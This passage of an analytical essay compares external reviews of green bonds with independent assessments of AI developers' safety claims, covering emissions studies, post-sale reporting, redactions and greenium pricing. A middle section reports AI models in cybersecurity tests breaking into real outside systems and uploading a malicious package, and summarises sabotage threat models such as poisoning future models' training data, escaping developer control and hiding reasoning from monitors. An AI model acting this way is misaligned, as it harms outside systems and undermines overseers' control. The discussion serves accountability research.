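Flammer favours the second explanation. The average green bond in her sample raised $260 million, while the average issuer had $33.5 billion in assets. The bond was therefore less than 1% of the issuer's assets and could hardly have cut the company's emissions by 13% on its own. She thinks the bond signals a wider commitment, and that certification makes the signal more credible because it takes managers time and effort.

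An investor choosing between two bonds can use the certificate whichever explanation is right, as long as certified issuers go on to pollute less. In Spence's example, education likewise helped employers identify productive workers without making them more productive. But a regulator considering compulsory certification needs to know which explanation is right. If certificates only identify companies that were going to improve anyway, requiring every issuer to get one would make it impossible to tell those companies apart from the rest, without reducing emissions.

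Matching can't settle the question. The companies in each of Flammer's pairs looked alike in the data before the sale, but one could have privately decided to close its coal plants when the other hadn't. She says she would have liked a setting in which companies issued green bonds more or less at random, but that such settings are hard to find.

Dinh, Eugster and Husmann (2023), in *Corporate Green Bonds*, found that companies with worse environmental records were more likely to get a review when they issued a bond. Yet the investments these companies had certified tended to be greener than those of companies without a review. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewed companies funded greener projects because they were greener to begin with.

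Reviewed issuers could still have chosen which project to submit. A polluter with one excellent project has a lot to gain from an outsider's approval, because investors won't take its word. Pyrgiotakis and colleagues cite work by Cardot and colleagues showing that certification is an issuer's best choice when investors initially doubt that it is green. In that case, the review identifies a good project at a bad company, which is useful to know, but the reviewer hasn't caused any improvement.

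The finding about weak performers may not hold everywhere either. *The Role of External Reviews in the Corporate Green Bond Process* (Eugster, Dinh and Husmann, 2023), a revised version of the paper, reports that strong performers were more likely to get reviews in Europe and in common-law countries, and weak performers in Asia. Its abstract doesn't repeat the claim that reviewed investments were greener. I would not build a policy on either version alone.

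### Larger samples and longer periods

Later work has made Flammer's result look less certain. Aswani and Rajgopal (2024), in *Rethinking the Value and Emission Implications of Green Bonds*, studied 5,179 corporate green bonds issued from 2013 to 2022. Issuers' emissions fell in the first year after the sale, but the reduction had disappeared after three years. Flammer, by contrast, had found a weak effect in the first year and a stronger one later. Issuers with high emissions before the sale, which have the most to cut, did not reduce them significantly.

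A sample of thousands of bonds also contains fewer separate cases than bonds, because some companies issue many of them. Ten issuers accounted for 23% of the bonds in Aswani and Rajgopal's data, so a few companies' decisions can have a large effect on an average across bonds.

Researchers at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked more directly how many issuers were greenwashing. In *Greenwashing in the Corporate Green Bond Markets*, Leung, Wan and Wong (2022) compared 371 listed companies' average emissions per dollar of revenue before and after their first green bond. They labelled a company as greenwashing if this figure had not fallen. It rose at 149 of the companies, or 40%, though their summary gives the share as "about one-third".

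The label "greenwasher" is too harsh for what they measured. They had no comparison group, so a company whose intensity rose by 2% while its competitors' rose by 10% would be a greenwasher by their method but a success by Flammer's. Any rise was enough for the label, however small, and the median change was a fall of less than one tonne per $1 million of revenue. A company could also get the label without emitting more than before if its sales fell, as many companies' sales did in 2020.

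Rising revenue has the opposite effect and makes issuers look good. According to Carrier Management (2025), the Bank for International Settlements found that issuers' emissions fell by more than 10% in the four years after they sold a green bond, and their emissions per unit of revenue by 30%. If both figures describe the same companies, their revenue must have grown by nearly 29%, and inflation could account for part of that growth. The 10% figure is the better measure of how much their total emissions fell.

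Leung and colleagues estimated that the probability of greenwashing, by their definition, was 12% for bonds from places with an official list of what counts as green and 36% for bonds from places without one. Governments that publish such lists probably differ in other climate policies too, so the lists may not explain the whole gap. Leung and colleagues didn't test whether external review made a difference.

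### Looking at the projects instead

Pyrgiotakis and colleagues avoided the problems with company-wide emissions by studying the funded projects. They used issuers' own reports on 203 green bond issues by European companies from 2017 to 2023. They estimated the emissions each project avoided by subtracting its emissions from those of a standard alternative, such as a similar building without the green features or electricity from the usual local sources. If a bond paid for €3 million of a €12 million wind farm that avoids 4,000 tonnes a year, they would credit the bond with a quarter of that, or 1,000 tonnes.

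On average, €1 million of green bond money avoided 271 tonnes of carbon dioxide and produced about 27 tonnes. Every bond in the sample avoided some emissions, but certified bonds avoided no more than uncertified ones. Pyrgiotakis and colleagues suggest that certifiers check whether a project is eligible but not whether it adds anything, so issuers may pick easy projects that qualify.

The average of 271 tonnes may overstate what the market achieved. An issuer that spent the money on something else and reported nothing wouldn't be in the sample. Dividing the credit among a project's funders avoids double counting, but it doesn't show that the project needed the bond. Two of the three researchers also work for MainStreet Partners, the company that supplied the project data. These problems affect the average more than the comparison between certified and uncertified bonds. The researchers acknowledge,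 though, that companies that chose certification may differ from the rest here too.

In the same study, larger issuers' projects avoided more emissions per euro, but total emissions fell only at smaller issuers. None of the companies with the best projects was among those with the largest company-wide cuts. A reviewer could therefore be right about every project and still appear to have failed if judged by company emissions.

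### Banks

Banks and other financial firms issued more than half of the bonds in both Aswani and Rajgopal's sample and that of Pyrgiotakis and colleagues. A bank usually lends the money to other borrowers, so the environmental effect depends on whom it lends to. But the usual measure of company emissions covers only a company's own emissions and those from generating the electricity it buys. It excludes emissions by a bank's borrowers, so a bank that doubled its lending to coal mines could still report lower emissions if it moved to a better-insulated head office.

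The borrowers' performance is more relevant. Aswani and Rajgopal studied borrowers that got green loans from financial firms that issue green bonds, and found no short-term change in the borrowers' performance. They took this as a sign that the lenders had done too little checking.

Apergis, Chesini and Poufinas (2025), in *Bank Green Transition or Greenwashing?*, found that external review of European banks' green bonds had a stronger effect on yields when it came from certifiers and auditors than when it was a second-party opinion. Yields are evidence of which reviewers investors trusted, but not of which banks kept their promises. Citing Flammer, they also note that over 90% of banks' green bonds had been externally reviewed, compared with 66% of other companies'. Researchers therefore have few unreviewed bank bonds to compare with the reviewed ones.

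### Which kind of review does best

| Study | Issuers | Result for bonds with outside review or certification |
|---|---|---|
| Flammer | Listed companies worldwide | Emissions fell by 14.4 tonnes per $1 million of assets, against 2.1 without certification |
| Fatica and Panzica | Non-financial companies | Larger fall in emissions |
| Dinh and colleagues | Companies | Greener investments |
| Aswani and Rajgopal | Companies worldwide | No significant link with falls in emissions, as Pyrgiotakis and colleagues summarise it |
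| Pyrgiotakis and colleagues | European companies | No significant link with emissions avoided |

*Green Bond and Carbon Emissions*, a research project on bonds issued by American cities and counties, also had a negative result. It found similar outcomes for certified bonds and bonds that issuers had labelled green themselves, though few of the bonds were certified.

Certification has the best claim to be the most effective type of review, mainly because of Flammer's result. It might work because issuers still have something to lose after the sale. Under the Climate Bonds Initiative's scheme, an issuer that breaks the standard must report this within a month of finding out, and the Initiative can revoke the certificate if the issuer doesn't fix the problem. An issuer with an ordinary second-party opinion has less to lose, since the opinion describes a plan on one date.

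But this finding is not firm. None of these studies compares what issuers did after second-party opinions, verification and certification. Researchers also define their groups loosely. For instance, Aswani and Rajgopal write in one place that third parties had endorsed 4,324 of the bonds in their sample and in another that 3,208 were certified. Specialist reviewers are also hard to judge because Eugster and colleagues found that strong environmental performers were more likely to hire specialists than to hire rating agencies. The specialists' clients would therefore probably look better afterwards even if the specialists had contributed nothing.

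### AI assessors have no comparable record

Despite their faults, these studies can match hundreds of issuers to emissions figures that companies calculate by common rules. Nobody has done the same for AI assessors' verdicts. Few verdicts exist to study, and developers replace their models within months. Harm from AI has no standard measure like a tonne of carbon dioxide, and usually only the developer knows what went wrong inside the company.

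For now, we can at best take a published verdict and look for later events that bear on it. One of the most detailed verdicts is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including the models poisoning the training data of future models and escaping the company's control.

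Anthropic's case rested on three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main worry was that the model might have learned to act on bad motives, or to recognise tests, without writing down its reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

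The review changed what Anthropic told the public. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's list of issues shrank from 23 in an earlier draft to 12 in the final version, although some of the 12 were new. This is better evidence of a reviewer's influence than any of the green bond studies offer, but it doesn't show that the review changed the models.

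Later events can hardly show whether the verdict itself was right. A year without catastrophic sabotage would be 99.9% likely if the true annual chance were 1 in 1,000, and still 98% likely if it were 1 in 50, so a quiet year is almost no help in distinguishing an excellent safety report from a badly mistaken one.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their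 surroundings were real. It did not find that the models had tried to conceal anything in the four cases.

These incidents don't show that METR's 2025 verdict was wrong. METR had reviewed claims about Opus 4 and 4.1, and about later models only if they fell within limits that Anthropic's report set out. Much of the reassurance came from Opus 4's trouble with long tasks, which is weak evidence about a far more capable model a year later. The incidents also weren't catastrophes, and none of the nine routes to sabotage involved a developer accidentally connecting a test to the internet.

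They do expose a gap in what the review covered. METR had worried that a model might behave well because it recognised a test. In the summer of 2026, models did real damage while discounting signs that they were not being tested. An assessor looking for hidden motives could miss this failure completely, because it can result from just a careless model and a mistake by the people running the test.

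The incidents also support METR's advice that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. Part of Anthropic's case in 2025 was that it hadn't seen worrying behaviour in use, which is only reassuring if someone was looking for it properly.

### What a proper test would need

Researchers would first need a dated list of verdicts, with the exact claim, the model version and the assessor's confidence for each. The list would have to include unfavourable and abandoned assessments, or it would have the same selection bias as published ratings. Researchers would also need a record of incidents and near misses, including those inside the company, with a common definition of what counts. Someone other than the developer and the assessor should decide whether an incident contradicts a verdict.

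Raw incident counts would be misleading. A model that runs for a million hours has more chances to cause incidents than one that runs for a thousand, so the record must include how much each model was used. A developer that searches hard for incidents and discloses them all will also look worse than one that doesn't search, just as a bond issuer that reports honestly can look worse than one that reports nothing.

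The test would also need a comparison group. In the earlier example, 30% of all issuers are unsound but only 8% of those with a pass are. If serious incidents followed the same pattern, occurring in 30% of unassessed models and 8% of approved ones, researchers would need about 50 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate among unassessed models were 15%, they would need more than 300 in each. A handful of developers won't produce that many independent cases soon, especially as models from one company share much of their training and safeguards.

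Minor incidents would provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. For example, assessors could predict how often a model will bypass a restriction in ordinary work, then compare the prediction with the developer's logs a few months later. Green bond researchers have never had a randomized experiment to separate the effect of review from the choice to be reviewed. AI developers could run one by having someone pick at random which of their internal systems get a deeper examination, then comparing incident rates.

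## What readers are allowed to see

Researchers can compare a reviewer's verdicts with later events only if somebody publishes both. Investors and the public depend on publication even more, because they rarely have the time or permission to repeat the reviewer's work. Issuers and AI developers are usually willing to publish a favourable verdict, but they are slower to publish the evidence behind it, the terms on which the reviewer worked, and what happened afterwards.

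### What each kind of disclosure lets a reader check

A published verdict lets readers check the client's account of it. Readers also need the evidence to judge whether the verdict was justified. The terms of engagement, including who paid, what the reviewer could see and who could cut the text, help readers estimate how likely the reviewer was to find and report a problem. A record of later performance shows whether the client kept its promise and, over many cases, whether the reviewer's verdicts are reliable.

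A reviewer can agree with a claim and still think the evidence for it is poor. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Some of the evidence came from a survey about how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release.

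A reader told only that METR agreed would have thought more highly of Anthropic's report than METR did. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could also see how its assessment changed as Anthropic prepared to revise the report.

### What green bond issuers report after the sale

Green bond investors can usually read the reviewer's pre-sale opinion, but they often get less information about how the issuer spent the money. *Green Bond Reporting* (Hunt, 2024), a study in the Columbia Business Law Review, examined this for American companies. Hunt used Bloomberg data to list all 155 green bonds these companies sold in dollars between June 2019 and May 2022. Bloomberg recorded 153 of them as aligned with ICMA's Green Bond Principles, which call for annual reports on spending. Hunt and his research assistants then searched for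 those reports.

He measured their quality by whether a third party had certified that the issuer reported its spending fairly (attestation) and whether a reader could tell which projects had received the money (detail). Naming a particular wind farm would meet the test for detail, but reporting spending on "wind power generation" would not.

| What Hunt found | Share of bonds | Approximate number out of 155 |
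|---|---|---|
| Some report on spending | 91% | 141 |
| A report with third-party attestation | 66% | 102 |
| A report that identifies the projects | 58% | 90 |
| Attestation at the level of individual projects | About 20% | 31 |

The 14 or so bonds without a report may include some whose reports Hunt's team couldn't find. The more serious weakness is that in about 70 of the 102 attested reports, the third party had not attested to spending on individual projects. An investor in one of those bonds might know that an accountant had confirmed $500 million of spending on wind power, but not which wind farms received the money.

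Hunt also found that more creditworthy issuers seemed to report better. He found only limited support for the idea that companies that sell green bonds repeatedly report well to build a reputation. He also found some evidence that bonds reviewed before the sale had worse reporting after it, while the Climate Bonds Initiative had found the opposite in older, global data. Both results may be right for their own markets, and a correlation among 155 bonds doesn't show that an early review makes an issuer careless. But an investor in an American green bond shouldn't assume that an early review means good reporting will follow.

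Hunt's main proposal is that ICMA should consider requiring a reliable third party to attest to issuers' reports on their spending. He thinks attestation is even more important here than for ordinary company accounts, because an issuer can misspend green bond money and still make its payments. The requirement would be most useful if it covered individual projects, since issuers could otherwise meet it with an attestation for a broad category such as "wind power generation".

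He also suggests that the firm that gave the opinion before the sale should monitor the issuer's reports and withdraw its opinion if they are materially deficient. Reviewers currently take a narrower view of their job. Nneka Chike-Obi of Sustainable Fitch told Eco-Business that a reviewer wouldn't necessarily have to withdraw an opinion on a sustainability-linked bond if the issuer missed its targets, because the opinion describes one point in time.

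A reviewer should find it easier to withdraw an opinion because the issuer hasn't reported than because the projects did little good, since anyone can see whether a report has been published. Issuers would also have some reason to take the threat seriously, because they often use a single opinion for several bond sales. But somebody would have to pay the reviewer for years of monitoring, and existing investors could lose money if their bond lost its green label. A reviewer might delay the decision to protect those investors and its client. ICMA could reduce that temptation by setting a date on which the opinion lapses unless the issuer has published an attested report.

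### Opinions that only lenders see

Borrowers who take out green or sustainability-linked loans can keep their second-party opinions private. Under guidance from the Loan Market Association, a trade body, a borrower need only show the opinion to the lenders in the deal, according to Eco-Business. The borrower should make the opinion public after "taking into account confidentiality and competitive considerations", which leaves a lot of room to refuse.

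Since 2021, the Japanese bank MUFG has arranged sustainability-linked loans for Royal Golden Eagle (RGE), a palm oil and paper company based in Singapore. In 2024 the campaign group RAN reported that it had found deforestation within RGE's concessions through satellite analysis. RGE replied that its creditors had approved the loans' targets based on an opinion by the consultancy ERM. One target was that by 2025 RGE would use only suppliers that complied with a policy against deforestation, peatland clearance and exploitation. Eco-Business asked ERM how it had done its review and whether it would update the opinion after RAN's findings. ERM declined to comment, citing its confidentiality agreement with RGE.

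RGE could therefore cite ERM's opinion in its defence while its critics couldn't read it. ERM may have examined the concessions carefully, or looked only at the wording of the targets. It may have warned the lenders about the problem that RAN later reported. The lenders could read the opinion, and their money was at risk, so there is a reasonable case for confidentiality in a private deal. That case is much weaker once the borrower uses the opinion to answer public criticism. Reviewers' contracts could require clients who cite an opinion in public to publish it.

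ICMA issued guidance in June 2024 to make sustainability-linked loans more transparent.

### What Anthropic agreed with METR

When the public reads an AI assessment, it is often in a similar position to RGE's critics, because the developer holds most of the evidence. When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October 2026, it said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

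Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Evaluators would see this information on the public's behalf and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An embedded evaluator can provide the expertise, but repeatability is harder because outsiders can't rerun an analysis of data they aren't allowed to see.

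### The assessment of 5 November

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which it had begun well before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people would. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR used its free tokens mostly for data analysis.

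Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. Readers who know these details can better judge the work, for example by recognizing that METR could have missed a problem that becomes obvious only when someone uses the models.

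METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Not everyone on the METR team agreed with the main estimate.

Readers can see only some of the evidence METR used. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Someone with only these figures could argue for almost no acceleration or for nearly a tripling. METR's final range, 1.3 to 3, is hardly narrower, so the evidence the public can't see probably did less to narrow the range than to support the estimate of "around twice" and the 80% figure, which are the two numbers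 most people will remember.

METR explained in the assessment's redaction summary that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broad power when the evaluator's purpose is to see such information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

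METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It used this right and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing sensitive information, but METR said the table and its notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

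This right gives readers more information than a text with undisclosed cuts would. Sangiorgi and Spatt found that issuers can hide unfavourable ratings when investors don't know which ratings exist. METR's readers know that important evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, so they can lower their confidence and ask for it. But they can't tell which conclusion it supports. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw this evidence might well reach a different conclusion.

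METR published an unwelcome finding on the same day despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had also read a private version of the August report. In the public version, Brinsa writes, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more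 informative than "less than two".

The public sentence wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic's own analysis. Nobody could have discovered this from the public version alone.

### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The four can publish independently on the topics agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and request delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)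 praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge.

The non-profit Transluce set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

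Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. These are the models for which the public most needs an assessor, because anyone can test a model once OpenAI has released it, but only a few outsiders will ever see an internal one.

Transluce negotiated some useful rights. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It may also disclose whether the limits on publication made a meaningful difference. Apollo Research, which is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations "meta-transparency". Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the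 pilot.

The power to delay publication can be as important as the power to redact. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. If an assessor discovers a way to steal a model, publishing it before OpenAI can close the gap would help thieves. But if the assessor finds that a model deceives its users, a delay could let OpenAI sell the model before customers hear about it. Contracts could allow for both cases by setting a maximum delay that the developer can't extend on its own.

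METR used another procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR might share. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a page on a news aggregator, includes METR's description of this step. A company that must approve each disclosure can keep evidence secret by doing nothing, whereas a company with only a right to redact has to object to prevent publication.

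Despite the stricter procedure, readers seem to have lost less to secrecy in May than in November. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference in subject may explain this. The May report covered the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside a company, while the November assessment covered how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which is probably a more valuable secret.

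| Arrangement | Company's control over evidence | What the assessor may say about missing evidence | Who else receives the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | May redact any non-public information | Whether findings depended significantly on it | Nobody reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | May request redactions, and allows no results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected conclusions | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
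| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Approves the non-public evidence that METR may share | Whether it was important to conclusions | Nobody reported |

### How strong the case for secrecy is

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is partly about safety. If METR's evidence showed other developers how to speed up their research, everyone would have less time to make the next models safe. Publishing such evidence would also seem inconsistent with Anthropic's public position, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies in September to "pace the frontier". Preventing misuse can be an even better reason to redact, for example when the evidence includes a working method of getting past a model's safeguards.

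But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a given redaction. The evidence that would help a competitor may also be the most informative about risk, because competitors and assessors both want to know which uses of AI accelerate research. A company could therefore redact only trade secrets, in good faith, and still remove the best evidence from a report.

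Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September for publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind an assessment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't think they should have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can see which evaluators are competent and tough, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

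She also thinks that competitors should learn more from each other about safety. Developers find it hard to share detailed information privately, so they mostly rely on public papers, system cards and risk reports, which often lack the details needed to copy a safety method. This complicates Anthropic's argument about helping competitors. We should want other developers to learn a better way of monitoring AI agents, even if we don't want them to learn a faster way of training models. Some information would help with both, but a developer could at least say which kind of secret each redaction was meant to protect.

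Cotra doesn't expect perfect openness. METR published an appendix on the methods it used to investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not the prompts or code. She attributes gaps in reports to evaluators' limited capacity as well as to redactions, so developers aren't responsible for all of them.

Developers could often release a less sensitive version of the evidence instead of removing it. For instance, Anthropic could have written in August that its estimate of the acceleration factor was between 1.5 and 2.5. Competitors would have learned nothing about how it had achieved the acceleration, and readers would have known that a factor above 2 was possible. Developers could then publish the exact figures a year later, when they would be less useful to competitors. That would be too late for decisions about the model, but readers could use the figures to check whether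 the assessor had interpreted the evidence sensibly. Unless a law requires disclosure, the developer decides whether to do any of this.

### A second reader of the full text

When evidence has to stay secret, someone other than the assessor can still read it, as METR has done for Anthropic's own reports. In October 2025, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. In March 2026, it read the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its published review covers the redactions (METR, 2026).

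METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the unredacted report on Opus 4.6 included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. This later review covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had no specific redactions, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold other evidence from that report. A second reader who receives only the full text of a report can judge the company's redactions, but not its decisions to leave evidence out of the report entirely.

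METR wrote the November assessment, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic is known to have checked its full text. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about it on 27 November. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he asked for either the complete report or an explanation of each redaction.

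Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) gave one reason for all the redactions: the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for the report in confidence by 11 December.

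Anthropic's stated reason is much weaker against this second request, because competitors would learn nothing from a report that the committee kept confidential. The committee might leak the report, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few people read it on Anthropic's premises without taking a copy.

Members of Parliament can press a company on the public's behalf, but few of them could judge whether internal training data support an estimate of twofold acceleration. The UK AI Security Institute has more of the necessary expertise and already works with Anthropic, though it depends on the company for access to models. Parliament could ask the institute to read the report and answer the committee's questions.

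OpenAI has agreed in advance that Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a second reader, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. OpenAI's managers therefore can't keep a bad finding from the board. But the committee is part of the organisation under assessment, so the public benefits only if the committee acts on the findings or discloses them.

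A second reader adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the assessor. In the earlier example, 76 issuers passed and 6 of them were unsound. If a second reader caught 3 of those 6 and rejected no sound issuers, 3 of the remaining 73 would be unsound, and confidence in a pass would rise from 92% to 96%. If it shared all the assessor's mistaken assumptions, confidence would stay at 92%.

The second reader would also have to report to the public. It could state in a page, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models, whether the assessor's conclusions follow from the full evidence and whether any important evidence against them was redacted.

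## Whether markets paid for reviewed bonds

Investors who trust a review can reward the issuer by accepting a lower yield. The greenium is how much less a green bond yields than a comparable ordinary bond. It is usually only a few basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and economists disagree about how much of it, if any, comes from the review.

### How researchers measure a greenium

Ideally, researchers would compare the price of the same bond sold with and without the green label. In practice, they compare green bonds with similar ordinary bonds from the same issuer. In *The pricing of green bonds*, Dorfleitner, Utz and Zhang (2021) tried to match each of 1,248 green bonds with two ordinary bonds that had the same issuer, currency, credit rating and priority in a bankruptcy, and were of roughly similar size and age. One had to mature up to two years before the green bond and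 the other up to two years after it. Only 250 green bonds had such a pair.

Researchers need the pair because yields usually depend on maturity. Suppose a company's green bond matures in seven years and yields 3.05%, while its ordinary bonds yield 3.00% at six years and 3.20% at eight. An ordinary seven-year bond would yield about 3.10%, halfway between them, so the greenium is 5 basis points. A researcher who used only the six-year bond would find that the green bond yielded 5 basis points more, and might conclude that investors disliked it.

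Bauckloh and Kirsch (2026), in *The Green Bond Premium*, tested how much the choice of method and sample matters by running every workable combination of those common in earlier research. Across their 518,262 estimates, green bonds yielded an average of 2.59 basis points less than ordinary ones, with a median of 1.66. In about a quarter of the estimates, green bonds yielded more. The biggest single source of disagreement was how many ordinary bonds the researcher matched with each green one, and whether they could mature before it, after it or both.

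Other differences between green and ordinary bonds can also distort estimates of the greenium. Green bonds tend to be smaller than the ordinary bonds they are compared with, which can make them harder to sell, and investors may want a higher yield in return. Tax treatment also affects yields. One early study found that American municipal green bonds yielded about 8 basis points more than ordinary ones, but it had compared taxable bonds with tax-free ones, according to *Where's the Greenium?* (Larcker and Watts, 2019).

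Strict matching avoids many of these errors but leaves out most of the market. The green bonds that can be matched come from issuers with plenty of other debt, such as Berlin Hyp, a German bank with more than 1,000 ordinary bonds. A small company selling its first bond is excluded, although its investors may need a reviewer most.

Many studies, including the one by Dorfleitner and colleagues, use prices from trading after the sale. A greenium in those prices suggests what investors would pay for the issuer's next bond, but it saves the issuer nothing on the bond already sold.

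### What five basis points are worth

On a $500 million bond, a greenium of 5 basis points would save the issuer $250,000 a year, or $2.5 million over ten years. An SPO can cost around $50,000, according to IFR's *Stimulating supply*, so the saving would cover the fee in about ten weeks.

This sum overstates the opinion's value because it includes the whole greenium. If investors would have accepted a yield 4 basis points lower for the green label alone, the opinion saved the issuer only the fifth basis point, or $50,000 a year. That would still cover the opinion's cost within a year.

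Small issuers have a harder time recovering the cost of a review. The municipal bonds that Larcker and Watts studied averaged $5.36 million, according to their brief for the Cato Institute (2020). On a bond of that size, a saving of 5 basis points is worth $2,680 a year, so an issuer would need almost 19 years to recover a $50,000 fee. Singapore's monetary authority has offered to pay the full cost of a review, up to S$100,000, partly to attract issuers who would otherwise stay away.

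Issuers disagree about whether reviews are expensive. Most describe the cost as low compared with legal fees, credit ratings and other expenses of selling a bond, according to AsianBondsOnline, a website of the Asian Development Bank. But in a Hong Kong survey cited in HKUST's *Building a World Top Green and Sustainable Bond Hub*, every existing issuer named the money and time reviews take as the biggest challenge.

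Many issuers don't seem to expect a saving anyway. In *Explaining green bond issuance using survey evidence*, Sangiorgi and Schopohl (2023) analysed answers from 86 issuers. Of these, 48% said that funding through green bonds cost them the same as through ordinary bonds, and 42% said it cost less. The issuers gave reputation, signalling to the market and a wish to curb climate change as their main motives, ahead of price. That weakens the financial motive for greenwashing, but issuers could still greenwash to gain a reputation they don't deserve.

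### Studies that find a reward for review

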